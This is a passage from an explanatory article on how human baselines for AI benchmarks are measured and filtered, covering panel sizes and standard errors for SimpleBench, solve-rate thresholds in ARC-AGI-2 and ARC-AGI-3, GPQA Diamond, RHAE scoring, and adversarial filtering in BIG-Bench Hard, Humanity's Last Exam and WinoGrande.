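The nine people may also have worked under different conditions from the models. According to Epoch AI, the standard prompt tells a model that it is an expert at reasoning and that it always picks "the most realistic answer". This hint helps with questions like the one about the ice cubes, so if the people didn't get it, the comparison slightly favours the models. Each model's score is an average over five runs, which makes it steadier without giving the model extra chances, as taking the best of five would.

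How far could 83.7% be from the score that people in general would get? One source of error is the choice of questions. The 213 questions stand in for all the similar ones that could have been written, and another 213 would have given a somewhat different result. The usual measure of this is the standard error, which for a proportion *p* and *n* questions is:

√(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) = √(0.837 × 0.163 ÷ 213) ≈ 0.025

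The standard error of the human baseline is about 2.5 percentage points. A range of two standard errors on either side, roughly 79% to 89%, should contain the true value about 95% of the time. This calculation treats the baseline as one answer to each question, which is close to what Tabbit describes. SimpleBench lists Claude Fable at 81.9%, less than one standard error below the human figure. The model's score is also uncertain, so the gap is too small to show which is higher.

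The choice of people adds a second error, which the formula ignores. Some people are better at these questions than others, so a group of nine could easily be better or worse than average. Suppose that people's underlying scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, which is not extreme for a test with trick questions. The standard error from the choice of nine people is then 10 ÷ √9, or 3.3 points. Combining this with the 2.5 points from the questions gives a total standard error of about 4.1 points. Since a sample of nine also requires a multiplier larger than two, the 95% range is roughly 74% to 93%.

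The two errors also affect comparisons between people and models differently. If the questions happen to be easy, they are probably easy for both, so part of the first error cancels out. The second error affects only the human score, and adding more questions would not reduce it.

By September 2026, Claude Fable was no longer the top model. Tabbit's copy of the leaderboard from 8 September lists its successor, Fable 5.1, at 86.6%, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%. GPT-6 Astra, at 83.6%, was nearly level with the human baseline. Tabbit labels these figures as unverified. The table below shows how many standard errors separate several models from the human baseline, using a standard error of first 2.5 points and then 4.1. It treats the models' scores as exact, which makes the differences look a little clearer than they are.

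| Model | Score | Difference from 83.7% | In standard errors, questions only | In standard errors, questions and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, an early model on the list | 41.7% | −42.0 points | 17 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, top in November 2025 | 76.4% | −7.3 points | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Claude Fable, top in June 2026 | 81.9% | −1.8 points | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, top in September 2026 | 86.6% | +2.9 points | 1.2 | 0.7 |

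Nine people were enough to show that o1-preview did worse than humans, and no plausible choice of participants would have changed that. They were arguably too few by November 2025, when the best model on SimpleBench was still more than seven points behind humans. These figures don't show whether Claude Fable was below the human level or whether Fable 5.1 is above it. The leaderboard shows that the models improved, but not when they overtook people, if they have.

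A larger panel could settle the matter. Under the same assumption about how much people differ, a gap of 2.9 points would equal two standard errors if about 75 people answered 25 questions each. Paying them about $130 each, as participants in San Francisco received for a session, would cost just under $10,000.

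## Filtering items by the share of people who solve them

Researchers can also use a panel's answers to decide which items go into a test. They write more items than they need, give each one to a panel and compute its solve rate. They then revise or drop any item that falls below a population accuracy threshold, which is the minimum number or share of people from a stated population who must solve an item for it to stay in the test.

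For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues gave 1,417 candidate puzzles to about 400 people. The team kept puzzles that at least two people solved within two attempts and excluded the rest as too challenging. It had deliberately prepared more than it needed, because adding puzzles to a testing session costs little. Reviewers then compared the remaining puzzles by eye and removed near-duplicates, pairs that a single program could probably solve. Puzzles that most people found easy went into a public training set. The evaluation sets, which provide the official scores, therefore lack many of the easiest puzzles as well as the hardest.

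In *ARC-AGI-3*, a game that does not meet the threshold goes back to its designer for revision. Of 414 candidate games, 135 ended up in the benchmark.

### At least two people out of ten

Both ARC tests require two people from a panel of about ten to solve each item. This rule supports the claim that each item is solvable by some untrained people. The foundation calls it an "easy for humans" threshold, which suggests much more than the rule shows.

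How hard an item can be and still pass is a matter of probability. Let *p* be the item's true solve rate, the share of the whole population who would solve it. If *n* people try the item independently, the probability that exactly *k* of them solve it is:

P(*k*) = [*n*! ÷ (*k*! × (*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

An item fails the two-solver rule if nobody solves it or only one person does. For an item that 10% of people can solve, the probability is 0.35 that nobody solves it and 0.39 that only one person does, so the item passes with probability 0.26. The table gives the probability of passing for other items, for a stricter rule of eight out of ten, and for rules that require the same shares of a panel of 50.

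| True solve rate | 2 of 10 | 10 of 50 | 8 of 10 | 40 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 20% | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 60% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

A rule that keeps items solved by at least two of ten people almost never rejects an item that half the population can solve, but it accepts a quarter of the items that only one person in ten can solve. The number of these very hard items in the test depends on how many the designers write. Suppose that half of 100 candidate items have a true solve rate of 10% and the other half 60%. About 63 will pass, including 13 of the very hard ones. With a panel of 50 people and the same 20% threshold, only about one of the very hard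 items will pass.

Each revision gives an item another chance to pass. If only 10% of people can finish a game, and its designer twice changes something irrelevant and sends it to a new panel, the game would pass at least one of its three rounds 60% of the time. Real repairs presumably make a game easier to understand and so raise its true solve rate, but the last panel's result alone will still tend to overstate that rate.

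The "at least two" rule also sets a number of people rather than a share, so it becomes more lenient as the panel grows. Between 2 and 10 people attempted each puzzle in the final version of ARC-AGI-2. If only two people try a puzzle, both have to solve it, so a puzzle that half the population can solve passes 25% of the time. With a panel of 50, an item that only 5% of people can solve would pass 72% of the time. Readers can learn little from the rule unless its makers also state the panel size.

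ARC-AGI-2's filter had another loophole, which affected puzzles with more than one test input. About two-thirds of the candidate puzzles had a single input, but 29% had two and a few had three or four. Chollet and colleagues required every input to be right for a fully correct solution, but their filter counted anyone who got at least one right. Someone with a 30% chance on each of two inputs has a 51% chance of getting at least one and a 9% chance of getting both, if the two are independent. In practice the gap is smaller, because both inputs follow the same rule and a person who has found it will usually get both. As a final check, two independent testers completed every puzzle in the evaluation sets, which closes the loophole for those sets if they solved every input.

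ARC Prize has published how many people played and finished each of the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. Players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The rates ranged from 2 of 14 players to 10 of 10, and ten games were finished by at least half of their players. Only one game would pass a rule requiring at least 80% of players to finish. The foundation made the public games easier than the hidden ones, so the rates for the hidden games are probably lower.

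### At least 80% of people

The threshold has to be well above half to support the claim that most people can solve an item. *StateSight* (Lin, 2026) used 80% in a test of spatial reasoning for AI models that can read images, with three kinds of item. In the first, the solver sees a cube net, a flat cross-like shape that folds into a cube, and says which face will end up opposite a highlighted one. In the second, the solver counts the blocks in a tower, including the hidden blocks that hold up the others. In the third, the solver counts the separate grey regions in a 10×10 grid, where cells that touch only at a corner do not connect. A program draws each picture and computes the answer from the same data, so errors in the answer key are unlikely.

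Thirty adults each answered the same 60 items, 20 of each kind. They had no time limit and could zoom in on the images, but they couldn't use a calculator or make sketches. They averaged 80.8% on the cube nets, 68.8% on the towers and 64.3% on the grids.

Lin didn't drop any items. She used the thresholds afterwards as labels, calling an item "human-easy" if at least 80% of the participants solved it and "human-hard" if fewer than 70% did. Only 19 of the 60 items were human-easy, so an 80% filter would have removed more than two-thirds of the test. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, answered the same items:

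| | 19 human-easy items | 22 human-hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 8 | 2 |
| One model right | 6 | 4 |
| Neither model right | 5 | 16 |

Together the models gave 22 of 38 possible right answers on the human-easy items (58%) and 8 of 44 on the human-hard ones (18%). Items that were hard for people were mostly hard for the models too. Part of this overlap may come from differences between the three kinds of item, since both people and models did best on cube nets.

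Lin considers the five human-easy items that both models missed the most useful for diagnosis. Each supports the clear claim that most of the panel could do something these models failed to do. But five items are very few, and Lin ran both models with extended reasoning switched off, so the failures don't show the models' best performance.

Chance affects a strict threshold too. Under an eight-of-ten rule, an item that 60% of people can solve passes 17% of the time, and an item that 80% can solve fails 32% of the time. A panel of 50 with the same 80% threshold passes the first item only 0.2% of the time but rejects the second more often, 42% of the time. An item exactly at the threshold has close to an even chance of passing with a panel of any size. Small panels are slightly more lenient because their results often land exactly on the threshold, which counts as a pass.

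Designers who want to be confident that at least 80% of people can solve each item must set the pass mark above 80% of the people they test. If they require 45 solvers out of 50, an item that 80% of people can solve passes only 5% of the time. This rule also rejects 38% of the items that 90% of people can solve.

### Experts succeed and others fail

GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, filters in the opposite direction. It has 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who held or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled non-experts answered 34% correctly, despite spending more than half an hour per question on average with free access to the web. Guessing would score 25%. The best-known version, GPQA Diamond, keeps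 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

This rule selects for specialist knowledge. Most non-experts would fail a hard logic puzzle with no science in it, but chemists would have no particular advantage, so the puzzle would seldom pass both halves of the rule. A question that depends on a reaction known only to organic chemists would pass easily. The remaining questions may require several steps of reasoning, but only someone with the right training can complete those steps. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) accordingly lists GPQA Diamond under knowledge-intensive reasoning tasks.

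The filter suits GPQA's purpose of finding questions at the limits of expertise. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists the best model, GPT-6 Astra, at 96.3%. That score is good evidence of expert-level performance on scientific questions, but it provides little evidence about whether the model can do what untrained people can.

### Why the filtering panel's score is too high

An item can pass a filter because it is easy or because the panel happened to do well on it. When new people try the items that passed, the average score falls, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. Researchers who reuse the filtering panel's answers as the human baseline will therefore overstate how well people do.

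Suppose designers write equal numbers of items with true solve rates of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, test them on a panel of ten people, and keep the items that at least eight of them solve. The panel's average on the surviving items is 88%, but a new panel would average 80%. More than a quarter of the surviving items have a true solve rate below 80%.

The two-of-ten rule causes much less inflation because it removes few items. If the true solve rates are evenly spread from 10% to 90%, the filtering panel's average is only about two points too high. Most of that excess comes from the hardest items. When an item that 10% of people can solve passes the filter, its average solve rate in the panel is 23%.

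ARC-AGI-2's results suggest a similarly small effect. Participants solved 62% of all the test inputs they attempted, including those the team later dropped, and 66% of the inputs in the selected puzzles. Removing hard puzzles must explain some of this four-point rise, so luck probably accounts for less than four points.

The effect is extreme for GPQA Diamond. If the set contains only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly, those checkers score 100% on it by definition, which doesn't measure how other experts would do. Artificial Analysis gives scores of 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts when describing Diamond, but these figures come from the full set of 448 questions. On Diamond, experts would probably score above 65% and non-experts below 34%, but finding out by how much would require testing new groups of both.

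Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, found the same error in a test of coding agents. They reanalysed 7,554 runs, some with folders of extra instructions and some without. A policy of adding the instructions depending on how the agent had scored without them seemed to raise scores by 2 to 3 percentage points. But when they shuffled the labels so that the instructions could make no difference, the policy still seemed to gain 4 to 7 points. This happened because the same noisy scores were used both to decide when to add the instructions and to measure the gain. On runs not used for those decisions, they found no significant improvement.

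Designers can correct for this by checking the selected items on a fresh panel. *Gulliksen's pool*, a paper on finding faulty items in psychological tests, recommends splitting a large enough sample in two, choosing items with the first half and checking the choice with the second. It also suggests flagging an item only if its entire confidence interval falls outside the acceptable range. For example, suppose a test keeps only items that at least 80% of people can solve. If seven out of ten people solve an item, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%, so it makes sense to test it on more people before deciding. If only five solve it, the designers can drop it because the whole range is below 80%.

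Only the items that pass the filter need a second panel, which limits the cost. Having ten new people try each of the 135 ARC-AGI-3 games would take 1,350 attempts. At nine games per session and about $150 per participant, including bonuses, that would cost roughly $22,500, excluding staff and rooms.

### What a low solve rate may hide

An item that only one person in ten solves may be hard, but it may also be ambiguous or marked too strictly, or the people tested may have been bored. The solve rate alone doesn't distinguish these causes. Designers should keep a hard item if they want one, rewrite an ambiguous one, and retest an item if people were bored.

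An item can also go unsolved through bad luck when the panel is very small. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of Dutch word puzzles, native speakers made three attempts at each of 200 puzzles, and 43 went unsolved. Some of those 43 may still be solvable, because if 40% of people can solve a puzzle, three people will all miss it about 22% of the time.

*ARC-AGI-3*'s designers look at how many players complete each level and watch recordings of their moves. This helps because games with similar solve rates can lose players at different points. In the published results for one public game, lf52, four of eleven players (36%) finished all ten levels, another four completed nine, and the remaining three completed one at most. In another, ft09, four of ten players (40%) finished all six levels, and nobody else completed more than three. Most people who failed lf52 had learned the game and got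 stuck or ran out of time on the last level, while those who failed ft09 mostly never got far into it. A designer could repair the last level of lf52, whereas ft09 may need a clearer beginning, or may just be hard.

Recordings can also show whether people were trying. A player who presses the same key for a minute probably isn't, unlike one who tests one wrong theory after another. ARC-AGI-2 made low effort hard to distinguish from failure, because it counted looking at a puzzle for more than five seconds as an attempt. Someone who skipped a puzzle after six seconds lowered its solve rate as much as someone who worked on it for ten minutes without solving it.

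Some researchers try to deal with this by excluding people with low scores. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) recruited 233 people online to solve ARC-like problems and analysed only the 220 who solved more than ten. This probably removed some people who weren't trying, but like the exclusions from the ARC-AGI-3 sessions, it may also have inflated the solve rates by excluding people who tried and found the problems very hard. The study also discarded problems that participants solved without looking at the examples, on the grounds that they could not have learned the rule properly. This criterion is better because it depends on what people did rather than whether they succeeded.

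When an item has written answers or options, the wrong answers are informative too. If people fail because an item is hard, their answers tend to vary. If many of them give the same wrong answer, the item may have a second natural reading or an error in its answer key. *The Shared Word* found overlooked valid answers to seven puzzles and added them to the accepted ones. *Image-Space Rule Discovery* (2026) gave four people 110 worksheet items, including ten that asked them to circle every dot. They got only 60% of these ten right under strict marking but 100% under looser marking, so the low score came from the marking rather than from any trouble with the task.

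However, agreement on a wrong answer does not prove that an item is faulty. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) searched for questions where the pattern of AI models' answers pointed to an answer other than the official one. It flagged six of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions it analysed, even though two experts had confirmed each official answer. Weaker models answered these six almost at random, while stronger ones tended to choose the same plausible wrong option. GPQA's question writers had designed such options to mislead non-experts. SimpleBench's question about ice cubes could produce similar agreement on the wrong answer, 20. A person still has to read each flagged item and judge whether the popular answer is defensible.

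A second panel can expose faults that the first one could not, especially if it comes from a different population. *ROAR-CAT* describes a reading test that mixes real words with made-up ones. One supposedly made-up word, "rackle", was far harder for one group of pupils than for three other samples. The researchers removed it after discovering that it is a real Scottish word meaning something like "impetuous". Pupils with larger vocabularies may have been right to mark it as real. If the second panel resembles the first but has more time, or earns nothing by skipping ahead, a jump in the solve rate would suggest that impatience caused some of the first panel's failures.

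### Choosing a threshold

A high threshold gives clear results. If at least 90% of people can solve every item and an AI system fails half of them, the system lacks something that most people have, although that may not be reasoning. The threshold also removes many ambiguous items. If an item has two equally natural readings and people get one try, about half of them will pick the intended one. Such an item has a 99% chance of passing if at least two of ten people must solve it, but only a 5% chance if at least eight must. ARC allows two attempts, which weakens this protection because a person can try both readings.

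The drawback of using only easy items is that systems reach the test's ceiling sooner. Once a system solves nearly every item, the test can't measure further progress. Chollet and colleagues made this criticism of ARC-AGI-1. Highly intelligent people could solve over 97% of it without much effort, so the test stopped being informative well below the limits of human ability. StateSight would have the same problem if it kept only its human-easy items, since the two models already answered 58% of them correctly with extended reasoning switched off.

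A low threshold allows harder items, and solving those is more impressive. But as with the NPR puzzles, failing an item most people also fail shows no weakness relative to them. Hard items also need more checking, because faulty items have low solve rates too and a low threshold won't remove them. Selecting items that current models fail also makes a test last longer, but it doesn't measure what people can do.

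Designers could use a low threshold to admit items and publish each item's solve rate, preferably from a fresh panel. Readers could then compare a system with people separately on the items that 20%, 50% or 80% of people can solve, much as Lin did with her labels. ARC Prize's data make this possible for the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, but the official scores come from the hidden games.

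## Turning human answers into a baseline score

To compare people with an AI system on a whole test, researchers have to combine many people's answers into one number. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara try the same four puzzles. Ann solves the first three, Ben solves the first two, and Cara solves only the fourth. The human baseline is 50% if researchers average the three scores, 75% if they use the best score, and 100% if they count every puzzle that at least one person solved.

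Researchers have used all of these as human baselines for the ARC series. ARC-AGI-3 adds another, the median number of moves among people who solved the item. If Ann solves the first puzzle in 10 moves, Ben takes 14 and Cara gives up, Cara's failure doesn't affect the median.

The pooled score, which counts an item as solved if anyone on the panel solves it, depends heavily on the size of the panel. If 20% of people can solve an item, the chance that at least one person solves it is 89% on a panel of ten and 99.9% on a panel of 30. Adding people therefore pushes the pooled score towards 100% even if the average person does no better. Pooling raises machine scores too. In ARC's 2020 competition, all the entries together solved more than twice as many hidden puzzles as the best single entry.

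### Two testers and 1,729 crowd workers

The first human scores on ARC-AGI-1's hidden puzzles came from two people, who got 97% and 98%. Chollet and colleagues give no details about the two people, and they list the lack of reliable human data on those puzzles among the test's limitations.

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested far more people, though on the public puzzles. The study recruited 1,729 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and covered all 400 training and all 400 public evaluation puzzles. Most participants got five randomly chosen puzzles and had three tries at each, as in Chollet's original rules. Participants learned after each try whether it was right. They earned $10, plus $1 if they had solved a randomly picked puzzle and described their solution adequately. Between 10 and 12 people attempted the typical puzzle.

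| Tries allowed | Training: average person | Training: pooled | Evaluation: average person | Evaluation: pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 59.9% | 96.8% | 47.8% | 95.8% |
| Two | 72.6% | 98.5% | 60.2% | 97.8% |
| Three | 76.2% | 98.8% | 64.2% | 98.8% |

LeGris and colleagues label the pooled figures "best", but no single person could have achieved them, since each participant saw only a handful of the 800 puzzles. For 790 of the puzzles, at least one participant found the solution. This is good evidence that ordinary people can collectively solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles, but not that any one person can.

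Individual results varied widely. On the evaluation puzzles, a third of the participants solved everything they tried and a sixth solved nothing. Of the 946 people in the evaluation group, 242 left before finishing. If they had failed all their remaining puzzles, the average would have been 55.9%, and if they had solved them all, 68.9%.

Both figures are far below the two testers' scores. The testers were probably more able or more motivated than the typical crowd worker, who earned almost nothing extra for getting a puzzle right. Easier puzzles can't explain the gap, because Chollet and colleagues report that the public evaluation set has generally proved easier than the hidden one.

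The choice of baseline changes how far behind a system appears to be. LeGris and colleagues compared their participants with a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that solved 42% of the evaluation puzzles in two tries. That was 18 percentage points below the average person and 56 below the pooled panel.

The choice of human baseline can also change whether people or an AI system score higher. In late 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private set with less computing power and 88% with more. Chollet and colleagues write that it surpassed "the nominal human baseline". Both results are well above the crowd workers' average on the evaluation puzzles but below the two testers' scores.

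### What 100% means on ARC-AGI-2

The leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 lists a "Human Panel" at 100% because at least two people solved each puzzle, which was the condition for including it. A reader who compares this score with the two testers' 97% and 98% on ARC-AGI-1 might conclude that ARC-AGI-2 is slightly easier for people, when its designers made it considerably harder. The leaderboard's comment, "At least two humans out of ~400 solved it", is also confusing, because no more than ten people attempted any one puzzle.

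The averages are much lower. People succeeded in 62% of their attempts at test inputs across all the candidate puzzles, and in 66% across those that were kept. Chollet and colleagues also aggregated the attempts by puzzle, which gives 75% for the kept puzzles.

The difference between 66% and 75% probably comes from weighting. If two people try one puzzle and both solve it, while ten people try another and five solve it, the average of the two solve rates is 75%, but only seven of the twelve attempts succeeded, or 58%. The two-solver rule widens the gap because every puzzle that only two people attempted counts as 100% in the average.

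Both figures may also be too high for the puzzles used in official scoring, because the team put the easiest puzzles in ARC-AGI-2's public training set. The foundation tests commercial models on the 120 puzzles of the semi-private set, each of which was solved by an average of about 4.8 people, according to a chart in the paper. If nine people attempted each puzzle, the average score would be roughly 53%. With ten people, it would be 48%, and with 7.25, the average number of attempts across all the test inputs, it would be 66%. The average person's score on the semi-private set is therefore probably between a half and two-thirds.

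*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) shows how the 100% can mislead. Land's system scored 72.9% on the semi-private set, the highest verified score in early February 2026, and Land took the remaining gap to the human panel as a sign of substantial headroom. The system could still improve on the test, but it had probably already overtaken the average person. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had scored above 90%, according to Alberto's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. That is higher than any of the estimates for the average person, though still lower than the "Human Panel".

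### How ARC-AGI-3 turns moves into a score

In ARC-AGI-3, the baseline is a number of actions. The scoring formula is called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"), and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* explains how it works:

1. For each level of a game, rank the people who completed it by how many actions they took. The baseline is the median. If an even number of people completed the level, it is the slower of the two in the middle, so with four finishers the third-fastest sets the baseline.
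2. Divide the baseline by the number of actions the system took, and square the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 10 scores 100% on the level, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%.
3. Limit the level score to 115%. A level the system doesn't complete scores zero.
4. Average the level scores, weighting each by its level number. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the total and the fifth for 5/15.
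5. Limit the game score to the weighted share of levels completed. A system that completes only the first four of five levels can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%.
6. Average the scores of all the games.

An action is a key press, a click or anything else that affects the game. Thinking between actions costs nothing. Here is an invented example of a system playing one game:

| Level | Baseline | System's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
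|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 16 | 25% | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 100% | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 16 | 115% (156% before the limit) | 3 | 3.45 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | not completed | 0% | 5 | 0.00 |

The last column adds up to 6.70. Dividing by the total weight of 15 gives a game score of 44.7%, which is under the 66.7% limit for completing four levels.

The limit in step 3 is 115% per level, although the foundation's own paper is inconsistent about it. The text of *ARC-AGI-3* gives a maximum of 115%, but its formula applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow 132%. The methodology page gives the maximum level score as 1.15, and *OPINE-World* (2026), which describes a system for playing the games, checked the official scorecards and found that they apply the limit after squaring.

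The difference matters because, as *Witness* (2026) explains, extra credit lets a high score on one level make up for a low score on another, though never for an unsolved level. A system that earns the maximum extra credit on the first four of five levels can take about 20% more actions than the baseline on the fifth and still score 100% for the game. Under the printed formula, it could take 68% more than the baseline.

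### From the second-best player to the median

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the baseline for each level was the second-best player, and no level could score more than 100%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that on 14 April the baseline changed to the median player and the limit rose to 115%.

ARC Prize gave two reasons for the changes. First, in at least one level, players had to make a choice before they had the information to make it well, and the wrong choice could make the lowest possible number of actions unattainable. Because the baseline was set by the second-best player, one unlucky choice could largely determine the level score. Second, because of the 100% limit, a player who fell short of the baseline on one level finished below 100% for the game, even after beating it by a wide margin on every other level. ARC Prize says the changes raised scores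 by about half a percentage point for both people and AI systems. *OPINE-World* reports that the update also replaced 15 of the games with new versions, so scores from before and after are not strictly comparable.

The new baseline differs less from the old one on the last levels, because so few people reach them. If three people complete a level, the median player is also the second-best, and if only two do, the rule picks the slower one, who is also the second-best. Five of the 25 public games had only two or three finishers, so the change of baseline probably made no difference on the final level of those games.

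The final level also has the largest weight. In the public game bp35, the ninth and final level counts for a fifth of the score. Two of the fourteen people who played finished the game, and the slower of them set the baseline for that level. The comparison group shrinks from nearly all players on the first level to the few who were good enough to reach the last one.

### The dispute over "100%"

According to the summary of *ARC-AGI-3*, people "can solve 100% of the environments", while leading AI systems scored below 1%. The 100% is the share of games that at least two people finished, whereas the AI score is an average of squared efficiencies. The Decoder, a news site, cautioned in its report on the launch that the test does not measure machines and people on the same scale.

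One of critics' two main complaints about the scoring is that the baseline ignores everyone who failed. Players finished the game in only 42% of attempts at the public games, and those who gave up don't affect the median for the levels they never completed. *VISTA* (2026) describes another game-based test, AI GameStore, which sets 100 at the median human score. That median can include people who play badly, because they still get a score.

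The other complaint is that the formula is biased against machines because it penalizes extra actions much more than it rewards saved ones. A player who takes half as many actions as the baseline gets 115% for the level, while one who takes twice as many gets 25%. Their average is 70%, even though both differ from the baseline by a factor of two.

The formula would penalize people just as heavily. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human score, which would make its models look better, but the estimate is plausible. Most players didn't finish their game, though many got partial credit. For example, ten of the 14 people who played bp35 completed at least six of its nine levels.

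A system that played exactly like a randomly chosen tester would therefore score about 48% on the public games. The comparison is unfair because machines are scored with the formula, while the human 100% was calculated differently. Some readers have taken the 100% at face value, including Alberto, who wrote in the same article on GPT-5.6 that humans "reliably score >90%".

In March, this error made little difference to the conclusion, because the best model at launch, Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% and was far behind people on either scale. By July, the error mattered a great deal. With the settings OpenAI recommends, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, which is 62 points below 100% but only about ten points below the average tester.

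ARC Prize responds to the critics that its core claim is about what untrained people can do. About ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two of them, typically five or more, finished it. In the published data, 16 of the 25 games had at least five finishers. This supports the claim that the games are solvable, and the critics' points about averages don't contradict that claim.

The foundation also justifies the focus on efficiency by defining AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that finishes a game by trying everything has not shown that ability. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the formula squares the ratio because a system taking twice as many actions as a person would otherwise get half marks, making it harder to distinguish nearly human play from clearly worse play.

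This is a reasonable choice for a test of learning efficiency, but it makes the score a poor measure of how much a system can solve. A system that finishes every game but always takes twice as many actions as the baseline would score 25%, about half the score of the average tester, who fails to finish most games. Publishing the share of games completed next to the efficiency score, for both people and systems, would show how much they solve as well as how efficiently.

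OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since passed the average tester's 48%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports 62.7% on the semi-private games with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features. These games are harder than the public ones, so people would probably average less than 48% on them. Even 62.7% is therefore probably better than the average person's score, although it looks like a clear failure when compared with a human score of 100%.

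With OpenAI's memory features and its highest reasoning setting, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize concludes that the model has surpassed human parity in action efficiency. But the people in the baseline had no particular reason to save actions. They were paid to finish games in a limited time, and pressing a key to see what happened was often faster than stopping to think. The model had no time limit between moves. Part of its advantage may therefore come from differences in how people and the model were tested rather than from faster learning.

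The score is capped at 100%, so it can't show how far a system beats the human baseline. *Memento 3* (2026) reports a system that scored 100% on all 25 public games with 7,518 actions, compared with a human baseline of 17,135. A system that matched the baseline on every level would also score 100%, with more than twice as many actions. *VISTA* reports total actions alongside RHAE for this reason.

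## Selecting items because current AI systems fail them

Many test designers take the items that people can solve and keep only those that certain AI models get wrong, a practice researchers call adversarial filtering. SimpleBench's makers, for instance, wanted questions that were easy for people but, according to Epoch AI, would still challenge the models of the time.

BIG-Bench Hard, a popular reasoning test from 2022, consists of whole tasks selected this way. Its makers started from BIG-Bench, a collection of 204 language tasks with 450 contributing authors (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026). *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) reports that they excluded every task on which the best reported model beat the average human rater, along with tasks that had no human scores, had too few examples or too many subtasks, or were awkward to mark. These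 exclusions left 23 tasks.

### Why people lead on launch day

Suppose a panel of people and an AI model each solve 700 of 1,000 candidate questions, and the questions people fail are no harder for the model than the others. The model then fails 210 of the 700 questions that people solve. If the designers build a test from those 210, people score 100% and the model scores 0%, although they did equally well on the candidates. If the designers instead kept the 210 questions that the model solves and people fail, the scores would be reversed.

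Real gaps are less extreme because neither people nor models give the same answers every time. When Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Humanity's Last Exam*, they rejected any question that leading models could answer. They logged over 70,000 submission attempts, sent about 13,000 questions to expert reviewers and kept 2,500. Models then scored between 2.7% and 13.4%. They call these low scores "partially by design" and attribute the few right answers to chance, since a model that failed a question during filtering may guess it correctly on another run. The exam asks for graduate-level knowledge that ordinary people lack, but the AI filter works the same way on easier items.

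A gap between human and model scores when a test launches shows that people can solve some questions that the chosen models cannot, but it reveals little about how common such questions are. Suppose designers write 1,000 questions that people find easy. A model that fails 400 of them has a much broader weakness than a model that fails four, but each would score about 0% on a test made from its own failures. The share of candidate questions that a model failed is therefore more informative than its score on the finished test.

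### Two equally good models

The filter also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose models A and B each solve 700 of 1,000 questions, with 550 solved by both. If the designers keep only the 300 questions that A failed, B solves 150 of them and scores 50%, while A scores zero. If they had filtered with B instead, the scores would be reversed.

A third model, C, can even come out ahead of both while being worse than either:

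| Model | Score on all 1,000 candidates | Score on the 300 that A failed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0% |
| B | 70% | 50% |
| C | 60% | 67% |

C makes more mistakes than A, but they are mostly different mistakes, and the questions that would expose them are no longer in the test. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) object that adversarial filtering rewards developers for building models that are different without being better. A developer could, for example, avoid the data used to train the filtering model, so that the new model shares fewer of its mistakes.

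### AFLite and WinoGrande

In 2019, language models were getting around 90% on versions of the Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) suspected that the models were exploiting patterns that the question writers had introduced by accident. Such patterns may be visible only across thousands of questions. For *WinoGrande*, they therefore had crowd workers write about 77,000 new questions, in pairs, with a blank in place of the pronoun.

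Three other workers checked each question. It stayed in if most of them chose the right answer, if they agreed that one option was clearly more plausible, and if the words around the blank did not give the answer away. About 53,000 questions passed. Sakaguchi and colleagues then filtered these with an algorithm called AFLite:

1. Use 6,000 of the questions to train RoBERTa, a language model of the time, and then discard them.
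2. Have RoBERTa convert each of the other 47,000 questions into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text inside the model.
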